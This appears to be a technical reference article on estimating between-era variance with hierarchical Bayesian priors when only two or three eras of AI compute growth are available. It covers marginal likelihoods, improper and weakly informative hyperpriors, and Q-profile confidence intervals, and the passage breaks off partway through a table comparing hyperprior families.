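# Estimating between-era variance from two or three AI eras

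## What a hierarchical prior over AI eras does

A hierarchical prior is a tool of Bayesian statistics for estimating several related quantities together. A prior is a probability distribution that expresses what an analyst believes before seeing the data, and Bayesian methods revise it as data come in. A hierarchical prior treats the related quantities as draws from one shared distribution, and the analyst estimates its centre and spread along with the quantities themselves. In the history of artificial intelligence (AI), the quantities are the rates of progress in successive eras, where an era is a stretch of time with one underlying rate. The rate may be the growth of the computing power used to train AI systems, or the chance per year that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person.

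Such a prior is useful to forecasters because AI's record is uneven. The field dates from 1956, but growth sped up sharply around 2010 to 2012, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took hold. Anyone forecasting now has to decide how much the earlier decades should count. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, an AGI forecast for the funder then named Open Philanthropy, Davidson handled this with a "regime start-time". Failure to build AGI before that date is very little evidence about the chances afterwards, so his model ignores those years and counts later failed years in full. His central estimate put 85% of the weight on a start in 1956 and 15% on a start in 2000. If the first year of research had a 1-in-100 chance of success, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises his probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%.

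Compute forecasts also draw on the old record. A central question in *Projecting compute trends*, by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI's inputs, is when growth in training compute will slow from its recent doubling time of six months to something like the earlier one of roughly 20 months.

### The compute record

The figures for the two paces come from Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They collected 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022 and estimated the number of arithmetic operations in each one's final training run. For each era, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that number against publication date and calculated the doubling time from the slope. To get intervals, they refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every compute figure by a random factor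 between one half and two because those figures are estimates.

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) estimates that training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010, with a 95% interval of 17.0 to 29.3 months, based on only 19 systems. In the deep-learning era, from 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0, from 72 systems). Compute for a separate trend of very large training runs, which began in late 2015, doubled every 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1, from 16 systems). The paper lists this three-way split among its more speculative contributions. Another set of its regressions gives a deep-learning doubling time of 5.6 months with a much narrower interval, 5.1 to 6.2. The wider interval comes from the paper's main results and is the more cautious choice for the calculations below.

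These are historical estimates, but the fast pace has held. The closest current match to the 2022 series is in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, where the training compute of notable models had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 as of September 2025, doubling roughly every six months. For frontier language models, the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave fivefold growth a year since 2020 (90% interval fourfold to sixfold), or a doubling every 5.2 months. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles more slowly, every nine months, but it is not directly comparable with training compute because those chips also run finished models for users.

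### Three ways to pool

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the underlying growth rate of the deep-learning era from only the first two doubling times. Complete pooling assumes that both eras had the same rate and that the two estimates differ only through noise. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a doubling time of about 13.4 months, which lies outside the published intervals for both eras. With no pooling, the forecaster estimates each era separately, so the deep-learning estimate stays at 5.7 months and the 58 years of earlier history don't affect it. A hierarchical model compromises through partial pooling, which moves the two estimates part of the way toward each other.

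Partial pooling can work well when there are many groups. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) covers about a hundred hard drive models, whose failure rates differ more than tenfold. Complete pooling, which uses a single rate for all of them, ignores those differences, while separate rates are noisy for drive models with few drives. Under partial pooling, the estimate for a drive model with a long record stays close to its own rate, and the estimate for one with a short record relies more on data from the others. A drive model with no record gets the population distribution. In years held out of the fitting, partial pooling forecast failures far better than complete pooling.

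An AI forecaster wants all of this, including a distribution for an era that has not begun, but has only two or three eras to work with, while the drive analysts had a hundred models. Complete pooling, the simplest option, doesn't help either. It is often the natural first choice for the modellers of biological systems who read *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026), because it has the fewest parameters, but with AI eras it yields the 13.4 months.

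### The model

The hierarchical model has three lines:

y_j ~ N(θ_j, s_j²)

θ_j ~ N(μ, τ²)

τ ~ hyperprior

The sign ~ means "has the distribution", and N(a, b) is the normal, bell-shaped distribution with mean a and variance b. The subscript j numbers the eras. In the first line, y_j is the estimate of era j's rate, and θ_j is the true, unobserved rate. The within-era standard error s_j measures how far y_j is likely to be from θ_j because the era has limited data. The second line gives the shared distribution of the true rates, which has mean μ and standard deviation τ. The between-era standard deviation τ measures how much the true rates differ between eras. Since τ is unknown, it needs its own prior, called the hyperprior. The mean μ also needs a prior, and a flat one, which favours no value over another, will do.

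This is the basic two-level model from Gelman (2006), *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, simplified so that each era enters as a finished estimate with a standard error instead of as individual observations. The model treats the eras as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the forecaster has no reason to expect any particular era to be faster than the others. This is a substantive assumption for AI, since many people would expect later eras to be faster.

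The model uses the logarithms of rates, so equal ratios are equal distances. A fall in doubling time from 20 months to 10 counts the same as a fall from 10 to 5, because growth becomes twice as fast in both cases. A normal distribution over raw months would count the first fall as twice the second, and would give some probability to negative doubling times, which are meaningless here. On a log scale, it also doesn't matter whether the model uses doubling times or growth rates. One is proportional to the inverse of the other, so their logarithms differ only in sign and by a constant.

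Sevilla and colleagues reported the doubling times, intervals and counts but fitted no hierarchical model, so the arithmetic from here on is original to this reference. The natural logarithm of 21.3 is 3.06. A 95% interval from a normal distribution spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is the difference between the logs of the upper and lower ends, divided by 3.92. For the era before deep learning, that is 0.544 / 3.92, or about 0.14.

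| Trend | Systems | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | y_j (log of months) | s_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) | 3.06 | 0.14 |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) | 1.74 | 0.19 |
| Large-scale, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | 2.29 | 0.20 |

The conversion is approximate. In all three rows, the upper end of the interval is further from the estimate than the lower end, even in logs, so a normal distribution somewhat understates the chance that growth was slower than the estimate.

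Because the scale is logarithmic, one standard deviation multiplies or divides a rate by e^τ, which is about 1.35 for τ = 0.3, 2.7 for τ = 1 and 20 for τ = 3. If the shared distribution is centred on a doubling time of ten months, about two thirds of eras should fall within one standard deviation of it. That range is 7.4 to 13.5 months for τ = 0.3, 3.7 to 27 months for τ = 1, and about two weeks to nearly 17 years for τ = 3. The last range is hard to believe for training compute, even though 3 looks like a modest number.

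The value of τ also fixes the amount of pooling. At τ = 0 every θ_j must equal μ, which is complete pooling, and as τ grows without limit the eras separate entirely. For values in between, take two eras, a known τ and a flat prior on μ. The model moves era 1's estimate towards μ by the share s_1² / (s_1² + τ²) of the distance. The best estimate of μ itself lies between the two eras' estimates, at a fraction (s_1² + τ²) / (s_1² + s_2² + 2τ²) of the way from era 1 to era 2. Multiplying the two shares gives the pooling weight, the fraction of the gap between the eras by which era 1's estimate moves:

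B = s_1² / (s_1² + s_2² + 2τ²)

With the deep-learning era as era 1 and the period before it as era 2, B is 0.65 at τ = 0, which reproduces the 13.4-month doubling time. At τ = 0.3, B drops to 0.15 and the deep-learning doubling time is 7.0 months. At τ = 1, B is below 0.02 and the doubling time stays close to 5.7 months.

### The break and the variance

In this model, the deep-learning break is easily confused with the between-era variance, τ². The break is the difference between the underlying rates of two eras that have already happened, while τ² describes how much the rates vary across the whole population from which those eras are supposed to come.

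The data measure the break fairly well, and they show that the speed-up was real even without a hyperprior. The two log estimates differ by 1.32, with a standard error of 0.23 (the square root of 0.14² + 0.19²). This means compute grew about 3.7 times as fast after the break as before it, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.9.

Knowing the break that well still leaves τ uncertain. If you measure two strangers, you know the difference in their heights to the millimetre, but you learn little about how much heights vary in their country, because the pair might be unusually similar or unusually different. Likewise, a 3.7-fold break could be ordinary in a population of widely differing eras or rare in one whose eras mostly resemble each other. The population of AI eras is also imaginary, so nobody can check its spread against data from alternative histories.

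Gelman makes the same distinction between a finite-population standard deviation, the spread among the groups in the data, and a superpopulation standard deviation, the spread in the larger population those groups represent. When there are few groups, the finite-population estimate is more precise. His example is an agricultural-style experiment with nine sources of variation, some with very few groups. Under flat priors, he plotted the superpopulation estimates on an axis running to 100, while an axis running to 8 was enough for the finite-population estimates. For the two compute eras, the finite-population standard deviation is the break divided by √2, or about 0.93, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.3. The uncertainty about τ is far larger than that interval.

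The break is the relevant quantity for a historian asking how much deep learning changed the growth of compute, but a forecaster needs τ to estimate what a new era might bring or to decide how much an old era should inform estimates of the present one.

### Whether anyone forecasts AGI this way

No published AGI forecast appears to fit such a model to AI eras. The quantitative methods in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues' (2026) survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, are expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-centric models and trend extrapolation. Davidson's "hyperprior" spreads weight over different rules for updating on failure, such as counting trials by calendar years, researcher-years or compute, and is not a prior on how much eras differ.

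Work on AI trends also comes close to a hierarchical model of eras. *Training compute of frontier AI models* (Epoch AI, 2024) compares a single exponential with kinked and broken ones. A kinked fit gives each segment its own slope, with no shared distribution linking the segments, so in the terms used here it does no pooling. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) does fit a model with shared distributions, using data on how long a software task AI systems can complete. However, its groups are 79 families of tasks, and the fitting doesn't use the systems' release dates.

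Gelman traces fully Bayesian work on hierarchical linear models back to 1965, and economists have fitted hierarchical models to successive regimes in economic data. Only the application to AI eras is new. Gelman warns that the choice of a supposedly noninformative prior can have a big effect when the number of groups is small, as in his example of three schools. The warning is especially relevant here because there are only two or three eras.

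## What two or three eras can reveal about the variance

The data affect the posterior distribution of the between-era standard deviation τ only through the marginal likelihood of τ. For each value of τ, this function gives the probability density of the observed estimates, averaged over the true era rates and their mean μ. The posterior is proportional to the marginal likelihood times the hyperprior, so wherever the marginal likelihood is nearly flat, the posterior has nearly the same shape as the hyperprior.

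Medical statisticians have studied this function closely because the three-line model of eras is also the standard model for meta-analysis, which pools results from separate studies. They often have very few studies to pool. The median meta-analysis in the Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical reviews, combines three, according to counts cited in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (Röver, 2017).

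### The marginal likelihood of τ

With two eras the derivation is short. Between-era variation and measurement error are independent, so y_j has mean μ and variance s_j² + τ². Subtracting one era's estimate from the other's cancels μ, and the variances add. The gap d between the two estimates therefore follows

d ~ N(0, V), where V = s_1² + s_2² + 2τ²

Under a flat prior on μ, the gap contains all the information the two estimates have about τ. The marginal likelihood is then the density of this normal distribution at the observed gap:

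L(τ) ∝ V^(−1/2) · exp(−d² / 2V)

The exponential term is tiny when V is much smaller than d², because a narrow distribution would hardly ever produce so large a gap. The other term, V^(−1/2), lowers the likelihood of large values of τ, because a wide distribution gives little probability to any particular gap. But this term shrinks slowly, and once τ is large, doubling τ only halves the likelihood.

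For J eras, Röver gives the general formula, which in the present notation is

L(τ) ∝ [∏ (s_j² + τ²)^(−1/2)] · [∑ 1/(s_j² + τ²)]^(−1/2) · exp(−Q(τ)/2)

Q(τ) is the sum of the squared distances between the estimates and their weighted mean, each divided by s_j² + τ². The weights are 1/(s_j² + τ²). When τ is far larger than the standard errors and the gaps between the estimates, each of the J factors in the product is close to 1/τ, the second bracket grows in proportion to τ, and the exponential approaches 1. The likelihood therefore falls like τ^(−(J−1)). The exponent has J − 1 rather than J because the mean is unknown and has to be estimated. The tail is 1/τ for two eras, 1/τ² for three and 1/τ⁹ for ten.

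The table shows the results of applying both formulas to the compute data. The two-era column uses the periods before and after 2010, and the three-era column adds the large-scale trend. Each entry is expressed as a fraction of its column's highest value, which occurs at τ = 0.92 for two eras and τ = 0.65 for three.

| τ | One standard deviation multiplies a rate by | Likelihood, two eras | Likelihood, three eras |
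|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.15 | 0.012 |
| 30 | 11 trillion | 0.05 | 0.001 |

With two eras, the data support τ = 10 slightly better than τ = 0.3. If τ is 0.3, growth rates typically differ by about a third from one era to the next, whereas if τ is 10, they typically differ by a factor of thousands. Anyone who rejects τ = 10 as absurd is relying on information other than the two doubling times.

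### Why a flat prior fails

A flat prior on τ from zero to infinity is improper because its total probability is infinite. It can still give a proper posterior if the likelihood falls fast enough as τ grows. With two eras, the likelihood falls only as 1/τ, which is too slow. The area under that tail is infinite because every tenfold range of τ, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, adds the same area.

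Putting a ceiling on τ makes the posterior proper, but then the ceiling determines the answer. For the two compute eras, a flat prior from 0 to 10 gives a posterior median of about 2.9. Raising the ceiling to 100 moves the median to 9.3, and raising it to 1,000 moves it to 29.

With three eras, the posterior's tail falls like 1/τ². The area under that tail is finite, so the flat prior does give a proper posterior. But the tail is long enough that the posterior mean is infinite, with about a quarter of the probability above τ = 3 and about 7% above τ = 10. A fourth era would make the mean finite but leave the posterior variance infinite.

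Counting powers in the same way explains the minimum number of studies that Röver lists for other improper priors. A prior that falls like 1/τ for large τ, such as the Jeffreys prior (a standard "noninformative" choice), needs two studies. A flat prior on τ needs three, and a flat prior on τ², which favours large values even more, needs four.

Gelman sees some sense in the two-group failure. In the limit, the flat prior amounts to concluding that τ is infinite and doing no pooling, and two groups give little basis for deciding how much to pool. He connects this with Stein and James's result that, for three or more normal means, some form of pooling has a lower expected total squared error than separate estimation, whatever the true means are. For one or two means, no method does better than separate estimation for all true values. But Gelman also finds it awkward for a Bayesian that the prior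 determines whether to pool before any data arrive. A forecaster with a flat prior would leave the two AI eras unpooled even if compute had doubled every 20 months before 2010 and every 19 months afterwards.

A flat prior on log τ, a natural-looking choice for a quantity that must be positive, fails at the other end of the scale, near zero. At τ = 0 the two-era variance V is s_1² + s_2², which is positive, so the likelihood is positive too, because measurement error alone could in principle produce a gap of any size. For the compute data, the likelihood there is about a millionth of its peak. But the prior gives the range from 0.01 to 0.1 as much weight as the range from 0.001 to 0.01, and there are infinitely many such ranges on the way down to zero. Their total weight is infinite, and a millionth of it is still infinite, so the posterior piles up at zero. As Gelman points out, this happens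 however many groups there are, since the data can never exclude a variance of zero.

### An interval that needs no hyperprior

Since these priors work poorly, it helps to compute a confidence interval for τ, which needs no hyperprior. The interval contains every value of τ under which the observed gap would be neither surprisingly large nor surprisingly small. If the model is right, d²/V has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. *Investigating the heterogeneity of "study twins"* (Röver and Friede, 2023) uses this fact to analyse pairs of clinical trials.

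A chi-square variable with one degree of freedom falls between 0.00098 and 5.02 with 95% probability. The gap between the first two compute eras is 1.32, or 5.6 standard errors, so the ends of the interval solve

1.32² / (0.14² + 0.19² + 2τ²) = 5.02 and 1.32² / (0.14² + 0.19² + 2τ²) = 0.00098

The solutions are τ = 0.38, the lower limit, and τ = 30, the upper limit. If τ were 0.38, a gap of 1.32 or more would arise only 2.5% of the time. If τ were 30, the typical gap would be about 42 log units, and a gap of 1.32 or less would arise only 2.5% of the time.

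So the same two numbers that establish the deep-learning break beyond reasonable doubt barely limit how large τ could be. If the shared distribution were centred on a doubling time of ten months and τ were 30, an era one standard deviation slower than the centre would need trillions of years to double its compute. Even the 50% interval, which misses the true value half the time, is wide. It runs from 0.79 to 2.9, which means that one standard deviation changes the doubling time by a factor of between 2.2 and 18.

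For three eras, the calculation uses Q(τ), which has a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom when τ takes its true value. *Statistical properties of methods based on the Q-statistic* (van Aert, van Assen and Viechtbauer, 2019) describes this as the Q-profile method, in which τ² is varied until Q reaches the upper and lower chi-square limits. For the compute data, the interval is 0.30 to 4.2.

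The upper limit falls sevenfold, almost entirely because there is a third era rather than because of its particular doubling time. With a similar standard error, any third doubling time between 5.7 and 21.3 months would have put the limit between about 4.1 and 4.8. A limit of 4.2 still allows a change of one standard deviation to multiply a rate by 67.

The evidence for the third era is also the weakest. The era overlaps in time with the second, and Sevilla and colleagues decided by eye which systems belonged to it, then chose a statistical threshold to match. They add that its slower growth might be noise. A forecaster who doubts that the large-scale trend was a separate era goes back to an upper limit of 30.

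The Q-profile interval is exact only if the estimates are unbiased, their errors are normal and the standard errors are known. Van Aert and colleagues simulated meta-analyses of medical outcomes that violated the last two assumptions and found that a nominal 95% interval could cover the true value substantially less than 95% of the time, especially when the underlying studies were small. The compute data violate them too, because the published intervals are lopsided and the standard errors are estimates. But this mostly affects the lower limit. Doubling both standard errors changes the two-era interval from 0.38–30 to 0.25–30. For the upper limit, the more serious assumption is that the true rates come from a normal distribution, and two or three eras are too few to test it.

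Pairs of clinical trials show the same pattern. In one of Röver and Friede's examples, two trials tested the antibiotic ciprofloxacin against a lung disease under nearly the same protocol. With the 28-day treatment cycle, flare-ups occurred at 0.98 times the control group's rate in one trial and 0.55 times in the other. The point estimate of τ on the log scale was 0.36, with a 95% interval from 0 to 13.1.

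Röver and Friede also fitted two Bayesian models to the pair, using hyperpriors that differed only in scale. The first hyperprior had a 95% range of 0 to 0.49, and the resulting posterior range was 0 to 0.51. The second had a range of 0 to 0.98, and the resulting posterior range was 0 to 0.92. The trial results barely changed either range. This is weak identification, in which the data support a wide range of values almost equally, so the posterior depends mostly on the prior.

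Similar-looking eras would be no more informative. Röver and Friede calculated that, for two studies with equal standard errors, the usual methods estimate τ as zero 68% of the time when it is zero and still 44% of the time when it is twice the standard error. If compute had grown at about the same pace before and after 2010, a forecaster could not have concluded that AI eras are all alike.

### More data inside each era

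Researchers have since collected more data on each era. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 428 notable models released after 2010, about six times as many as in the 2022 estimate, and found growth of 4.7-fold a year (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2), or a doubling time of 5.4 months. With this estimate, the within-era standard error falls from 0.19 to about 0.04.

Replacing the old estimate with the new one widens the gap between the eras slightly, to 1.38, or 9.6 standard errors. The 95% interval for τ becomes 0.42 to 31. The fivefold gain in precision raises the lower limit slightly, and the wider gap raises the upper limit.

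Even if unlimited data let us know every era's true rate exactly, τ would remain uncertain because the eras would still be a small sample. If S is the standard deviation of the J true rates, calculated with divisor J − 1, then (J − 1)S²/τ² has a chi-square distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution does not depend on the number of systems in each era. The table gives the resulting intervals for τ, first as multiples of S and then for S = 0.93, the value for the first two compute eras.

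| Eras with exactly known rates | 95% interval for τ, as a multiple of S | 95% interval for τ if S = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45–32 | 0.42–30 |
| 3 | 0.52–6.3 | 0.49–5.9 |
| 5 | 0.60–2.9 | 0.56–2.7 |
| 10 | 0.69–1.8 | 0.64–1.7 |
| 20 | 0.76–1.5 | 0.71–1.4 |

Perfect knowledge of two eras would only narrow the interval from 0.38–30 to 0.42–30. A third era would lower the upper limit far more than any amount of research on the first two. Even with five eras, one standard deviation could still multiply a rate by about 15. Getting the upper limit below twice the observed spread takes about ten eras, and AI research has lasted only 70 years.

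### The eras observed and the population behind them

S is the finite-population standard deviation from the previous section, and τ is the superpopulation standard deviation. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, uses the two-group case to distinguish them. With plenty of data in both groups, an analyst knows S accurately, since S² is half the squared difference between the two group values. But that squared difference is also the only evidence about τ², and it is proportional to a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom.

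Epoch AI's larger dataset narrows the 95% interval for S from roughly 0.6–1.3 to about 0.8–1.2, and enough data would shrink it to a point. But the interval for τ hardly changes, because it also reflects chance in which eras occurred.

The spread among the observed eras is easy to confuse with τ, the spread in the wider population of eras, because in classical statistics the best single guess for both is often the same number. Someone who calculates a spread of 0.93 and uses it as τ has a reasonable point estimate but ignores its uncertainty. This mistake is harmless with twenty groups, but with two it replaces an interval from 0.38 to 30 with a single value.

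One option is to report only S, which is often enough to describe an experiment. But Zaslavsky writes in *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"* that he rarely wants to estimate the finite-population variance. In his example, economists study all 50 US states, which are the entire population, but treat them as a sample from a larger hypothetical population when looking for a general law. In *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"*, Gelman (2005) accepts that the superpopulation is the relevant one for predicting new groups, and adds that its variance is inherently hard to estimate even with five groups.

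### Three schools

Gelman's 2006 paper on priors for variance parameters contains the best-known demonstration of the problem. His data came from experiments at eight schools on coaching for the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), a US college admissions test then scored from 200 to 800. Each experiment gave an estimate of how many points the coaching added, and the between-school standard deviation measured how much the true effects varied. Gelman judged that this standard deviation could not realistically exceed about 100 points. A flat prior had worked well with all eight schools, so he refitted the model to the first three alone.

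Under the same flat prior, the posterior now had an extremely long right tail, which included values too high to be reasonable for a test on this scale. Gelman expected this, because with one fewer school the tail would have had infinite area. The tail makes large values of the standard deviation look plausible, so the model pools the estimates for individual schools too little.

He then replaced the flat prior with a half-Cauchy distribution with scale 25, which is the positive half of a bell-like curve with very heavy tails. Its density at τ is proportional to 1/(τ² + 25²), so it changes slowly at small values and falls like 1/τ² at large ones. Half its probability lies below the scale of 25 points. The three-group likelihood also falls like 1/τ², so the posterior falls like 1/τ⁴, which is fast enough for its mean and variance to be finite. With two groups, the posterior would fall like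 1/τ³ and would still be proper.

In Gelman's plots, the new posterior followed the marginal likelihood at the low end and lost much of the unrealistic upper tail. He calls such a prior weakly informative because it deliberately contains less information than the analyst has. He chose the 25, rather than estimating it from the three schools, to be a bit higher than he expected the standard deviation to be. He could form that expectation because he knew how the test was scored and how much coaching could plausibly change a score.

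## How the common hyperpriors behave

The half-Cauchy that Gelman used for the three-schools example is one of five common families of hyperprior. The table lists their densities without constant factors. The analyst chooses a, b, A and λ.

| Hyperprior | Density of τ | Near τ = 0 | For large τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-gamma(a, b) on τ² | τ^(−(2a+1)) · exp(−b/τ²) | falls to zero | falls like τ^(−(2a+1)) |
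| Half-Cauchy, scale A | 1/(τ² + A²) | flat and positive | falls like τ^(−2) |
| Exponential, rate λ | exp(−λτ) | positive, falling steadily | falls exponentially |
| Half-normal, scale A | exp(−τ²/2A²) | flat and positive | falls faster than exponentially |
| Uniform from 0 to A | constant | flat and positive | zero above A |

All five priors are proper, so they avoid the problems that infinite area causes for flat priors. But Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) warn in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* that with few studies the posterior may closely resemble the prior, so the analyst must justify the prior's shape. With two eras, a short calculation turns that shape into something easier to judge.

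### A hyperprior on τ is a prior on the break

Write δ for the true break, θ_2 − θ_1. Given τ, it has the distribution already derived for the measured gap, but without the measurement error: N(0, 2τ²). Averaging over the hyperprior p(τ) gives the prior on the break itself:

p(δ) = ∫ N(δ; 0, 2τ²) p(τ) dτ

The prior on the difference δ is the only prior information the model has about the two rates. Their average, (θ_1 + θ_2)/2, is independent of δ, and a flat prior on μ makes the prior on that average flat too. The data inform δ only through the measured gap d, which has the distribution N(δ, s_1² + s_2²). A forecaster who writes down p(δ) directly, without τ or a population of eras, therefore gets the same estimates for both eras as one who builds the full hierarchical model.

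This is a serious limit on what the hierarchy can do. With a hundred hard drive models, the differences among ninety-nine of them show how far the hundredth is likely to lie from the rest. Two eras have only one difference between them. The model has no other breaks from which to learn a typical size, so everything it assumes about typical breaks, beyond the one on display, comes from the hyperprior. A third era adds a second difference governed by the same τ, and only then can one break inform the estimate of another. (A forecast for an era that hasn't begun still needs τ, even when there are only two eras to learn from.)

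### Inverse-gamma

The inverse-gamma became popular because it made computation easy. Bayesian software often fits hierarchical models by Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown in turn from its distribution given the current values of all the others. If the prior on τ² is inverse-gamma(a, b), then τ² still has an inverse-gamma distribution once μ and the true rates of J eras are given:

τ² | θ, μ ~ inverse-gamma(a + J/2, b + ½ ∑ (θ_j − μ)²)

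The inverse-gamma prior on τ² is conditionally conjugate, meaning that if the true rates were known, the posterior for τ² would also be inverse-gamma. This lets the computer draw τ² with a standard routine, conditional on values for the true rates. Because the true rates are in fact unknown, the posterior given only the measured rates is not inverse-gamma.

The formula also lets an analyst read the prior as imaginary data. Brehm, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models*, treat 2a as the number of imaginary groups and b/a as their average squared distance from the mean. Inverse-gamma(1, 1) is then equivalent to two imaginary eras, each about one log unit (a factor of 2.7) from the mean. These count for twice as much as two real eras, which supply only one degree of freedom about τ because the model must also estimate μ from them.

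Gelman showed that Gibbs sampling works as easily for a wider class of priors, including the half-Cauchy, as it does for the inverse-gamma, if the analyst writes each group's deviation from the mean as the product of two unknowns. Röver and colleagues add that the inverse-gamma suits a different problem, estimating the variance of numbers observed directly around a known mean. Two unequal observations rule out a variance of zero in that problem, but not in a hierarchical model, where measurement error alone could have produced the difference.

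*On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (Polson and Scott, 2011) mainly argues that a prior density that vanishes at τ = 0 pushes the posterior away from zero whatever the data, because the marginal likelihood stays positive there. The push is strongest near zero, where pooling would help most.

For the break, the integral has a simple answer. Since 2τ² has an inverse-gamma(a, 2b) distribution, averaging the normal density over it gives

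p(δ) ∝ (1 + δ²/4b)^(−(a + ½))

This is a Student-t distribution with 2a degrees of freedom and scale √(2b/a). It is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails, and the fewer the degrees of freedom, the heavier the tails. Inverse-gamma(1, 1) gives a t with two degrees of freedom and a scale of 1.41. Under that prior, half the time growth in one era is more than 3.2 times as fast as in the other, and about a quarter of the time it is more than ten times as fast.

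The inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior almost excludes small values of τ, but it still gives a 33% chance that the two rates are within a factor of two of each other, because two draws from a wide distribution can land close together by luck. So if compute had grown at nearly the same pace in both eras, a forecaster using this prior would have had to attribute the similarity to coincidence and keep expecting large breaks.

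Many analysts set both numbers to a small value such as 0.001 in the hope of a neutral prior, as the examples for the widely used BUGS software did. The resulting prior on the break is a Student-t with 0.002 degrees of freedom, whose tails are so heavy that almost all of its probability lies on implausibly large breaks. The statistician Dan Simpson calculated in a blog post, *justify my love* (2018), that only about 1% of the prior's probability lies on standard deviations below 7.2. For AI eras, a τ of 7.2 would mean that a change of one standard deviation multiplies a rate by more than 1,300.

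### Half-Cauchy

A half-Cauchy on τ produces a distribution for the break called the horseshoe. It has no simple formula, but Carvalho, Polson and Scott (2010), in *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals*, proved tight bounds. With x = δ/(√2 · A),

(K/2) · ln(1 + 4/x²) < p(x) < K · ln(1 + 2/x²), where K = 1/√(2π³) ≈ 0.127

As x approaches zero, both bounds grow without limit, so the density has an infinitely tall spike at "no break". For large x, both fall like 1/x², so very large breaks still have a noticeable share of the probability. Even so, with A = 1, only about 2% of the probability lies on breaks smaller than 1%.

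Carvalho and colleagues designed the horseshoe for problems with many unknowns, most of them near zero and a few large, and gave each unknown its own half-Cauchy scale. A model of two AI eras is the same model with a single unknown, the break. The horseshoe is named after the prior distribution of the share by which the model shrinks a measured value towards zero. In their standard case, this distribution is U-shaped, with most of its weight near no shrinkage and near total shrinkage. They also proved that the amount of shrinkage falls towards zero as the measured value grows. A forecaster who adopts a half-Cauchy in effect assumes that a small measured break is mostly noise and that a large, clear one is about as big as measured.

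Any hyperprior with a positive density at τ = 0 puts a spike at δ = 0, meaning no break. This includes the half-Cauchy, the exponential, the half-normal and the uniform. The spike arises because the height of N(δ; 0, 2τ²) at δ = 0 is proportional to 1/τ, and the area under 1/τ near zero is infinite. The inverse-gamma density falls to zero fast enough as τ approaches zero to avoid the spike.

Polson and Scott recommend the half-Cauchy as the default when an analyst needs a proper prior. Besides making the argument about zero, they calculated its classical risk, the average squared error of the estimates for fixed true values. For 7 and for 15 unknown means, the risk was close to that of the James–Stein estimator, a classical pooling method. In an example with ten means, separate estimates had an expected total squared error of 10, and the half-Cauchy estimates had 8.6. Other priors in the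 family they studied did better when the true means were near zero but worse elsewhere, and Polson and Scott call the half-Cauchy a sensible "middle ground". They also simulated 50 means, 45 of them exactly zero, and found that an inverse-gamma prior pulled the estimated spread upwards, away from the values best supported by the data.

The risk results don't apply to two eras, because Stein and James's guarantee for pooling needs at least three means. The argument about the density at zero still applies, because it depends on the shape of the likelihood and not on the number of groups. But it supports the exponential, half-normal and uniform hyperpriors equally, and it has no bearing on the upper tail, where data from two eras are least informative.

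### Half-normal, exponential and uniform

Gelman later switched to a prior with a lighter tail. In 2006 he recommended the half-Cauchy as a reasonable starting point when there are few groups, because its gentle slope would let strong data dominate. In the 2018 blog post *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, he reported that he and his colleagues now favoured a half-normal with scale 1.

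Simpson's post explains why the group had become less enthusiastic about the half-Cauchy. Its extreme tail made computation difficult, and some restraint on large values turned out to improve estimates in sparse problems too. The decisive objection for him was that data simulated from a model with a half-Cauchy prior are often wildly implausible. He wants a prior to produce a range of simulated data sets only slightly broader than the range of believable ones, a property he calls containment.

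Simpson prefers an exponential prior, which he and colleagues derived in *Penalising model component complexity* (2014). They start from the simplest version of a model, here the one with τ = 0, and penalise distance from it at a constant rate, which gives an exponential density. The analyst sets this rate by choosing a value U and a small probability, such as 10%, that τ exceeds it. The paper mentions one setting where the exponential tail was too light, the sparse problem for which the horseshoe prior was designed.

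The uniform prior on τ has the longest record as a "neutral" choice, and Gelman's 2006 advice was to start with it when there are at least five groups. However, it is biased towards large values. If τ were really drawn uniformly between 0 and some ceiling A, an analyst who used that ceiling would be right on average, but one who removed it would also average over larger values and so overestimate τ. With two eras, the flat prior prevents all pooling because, as A grows, the prior on the break, p(δ), flattens towards a constant, which makes the measured gap the best estimate of the break.

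The next table compares the five families, all with a median of 1 for τ so that they differ only in shape. The percentages give the prior chance that two eras' growth rates differ by the stated factor. They are original calculations from the integral for p(δ).

| Hyperprior with median τ = 1 | Less than 1.25-fold | More than 10-fold | More than 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-gamma(1, 0.69) on τ² | 13% | 19% | 2.8% |
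| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 23% | 26% | 10% |
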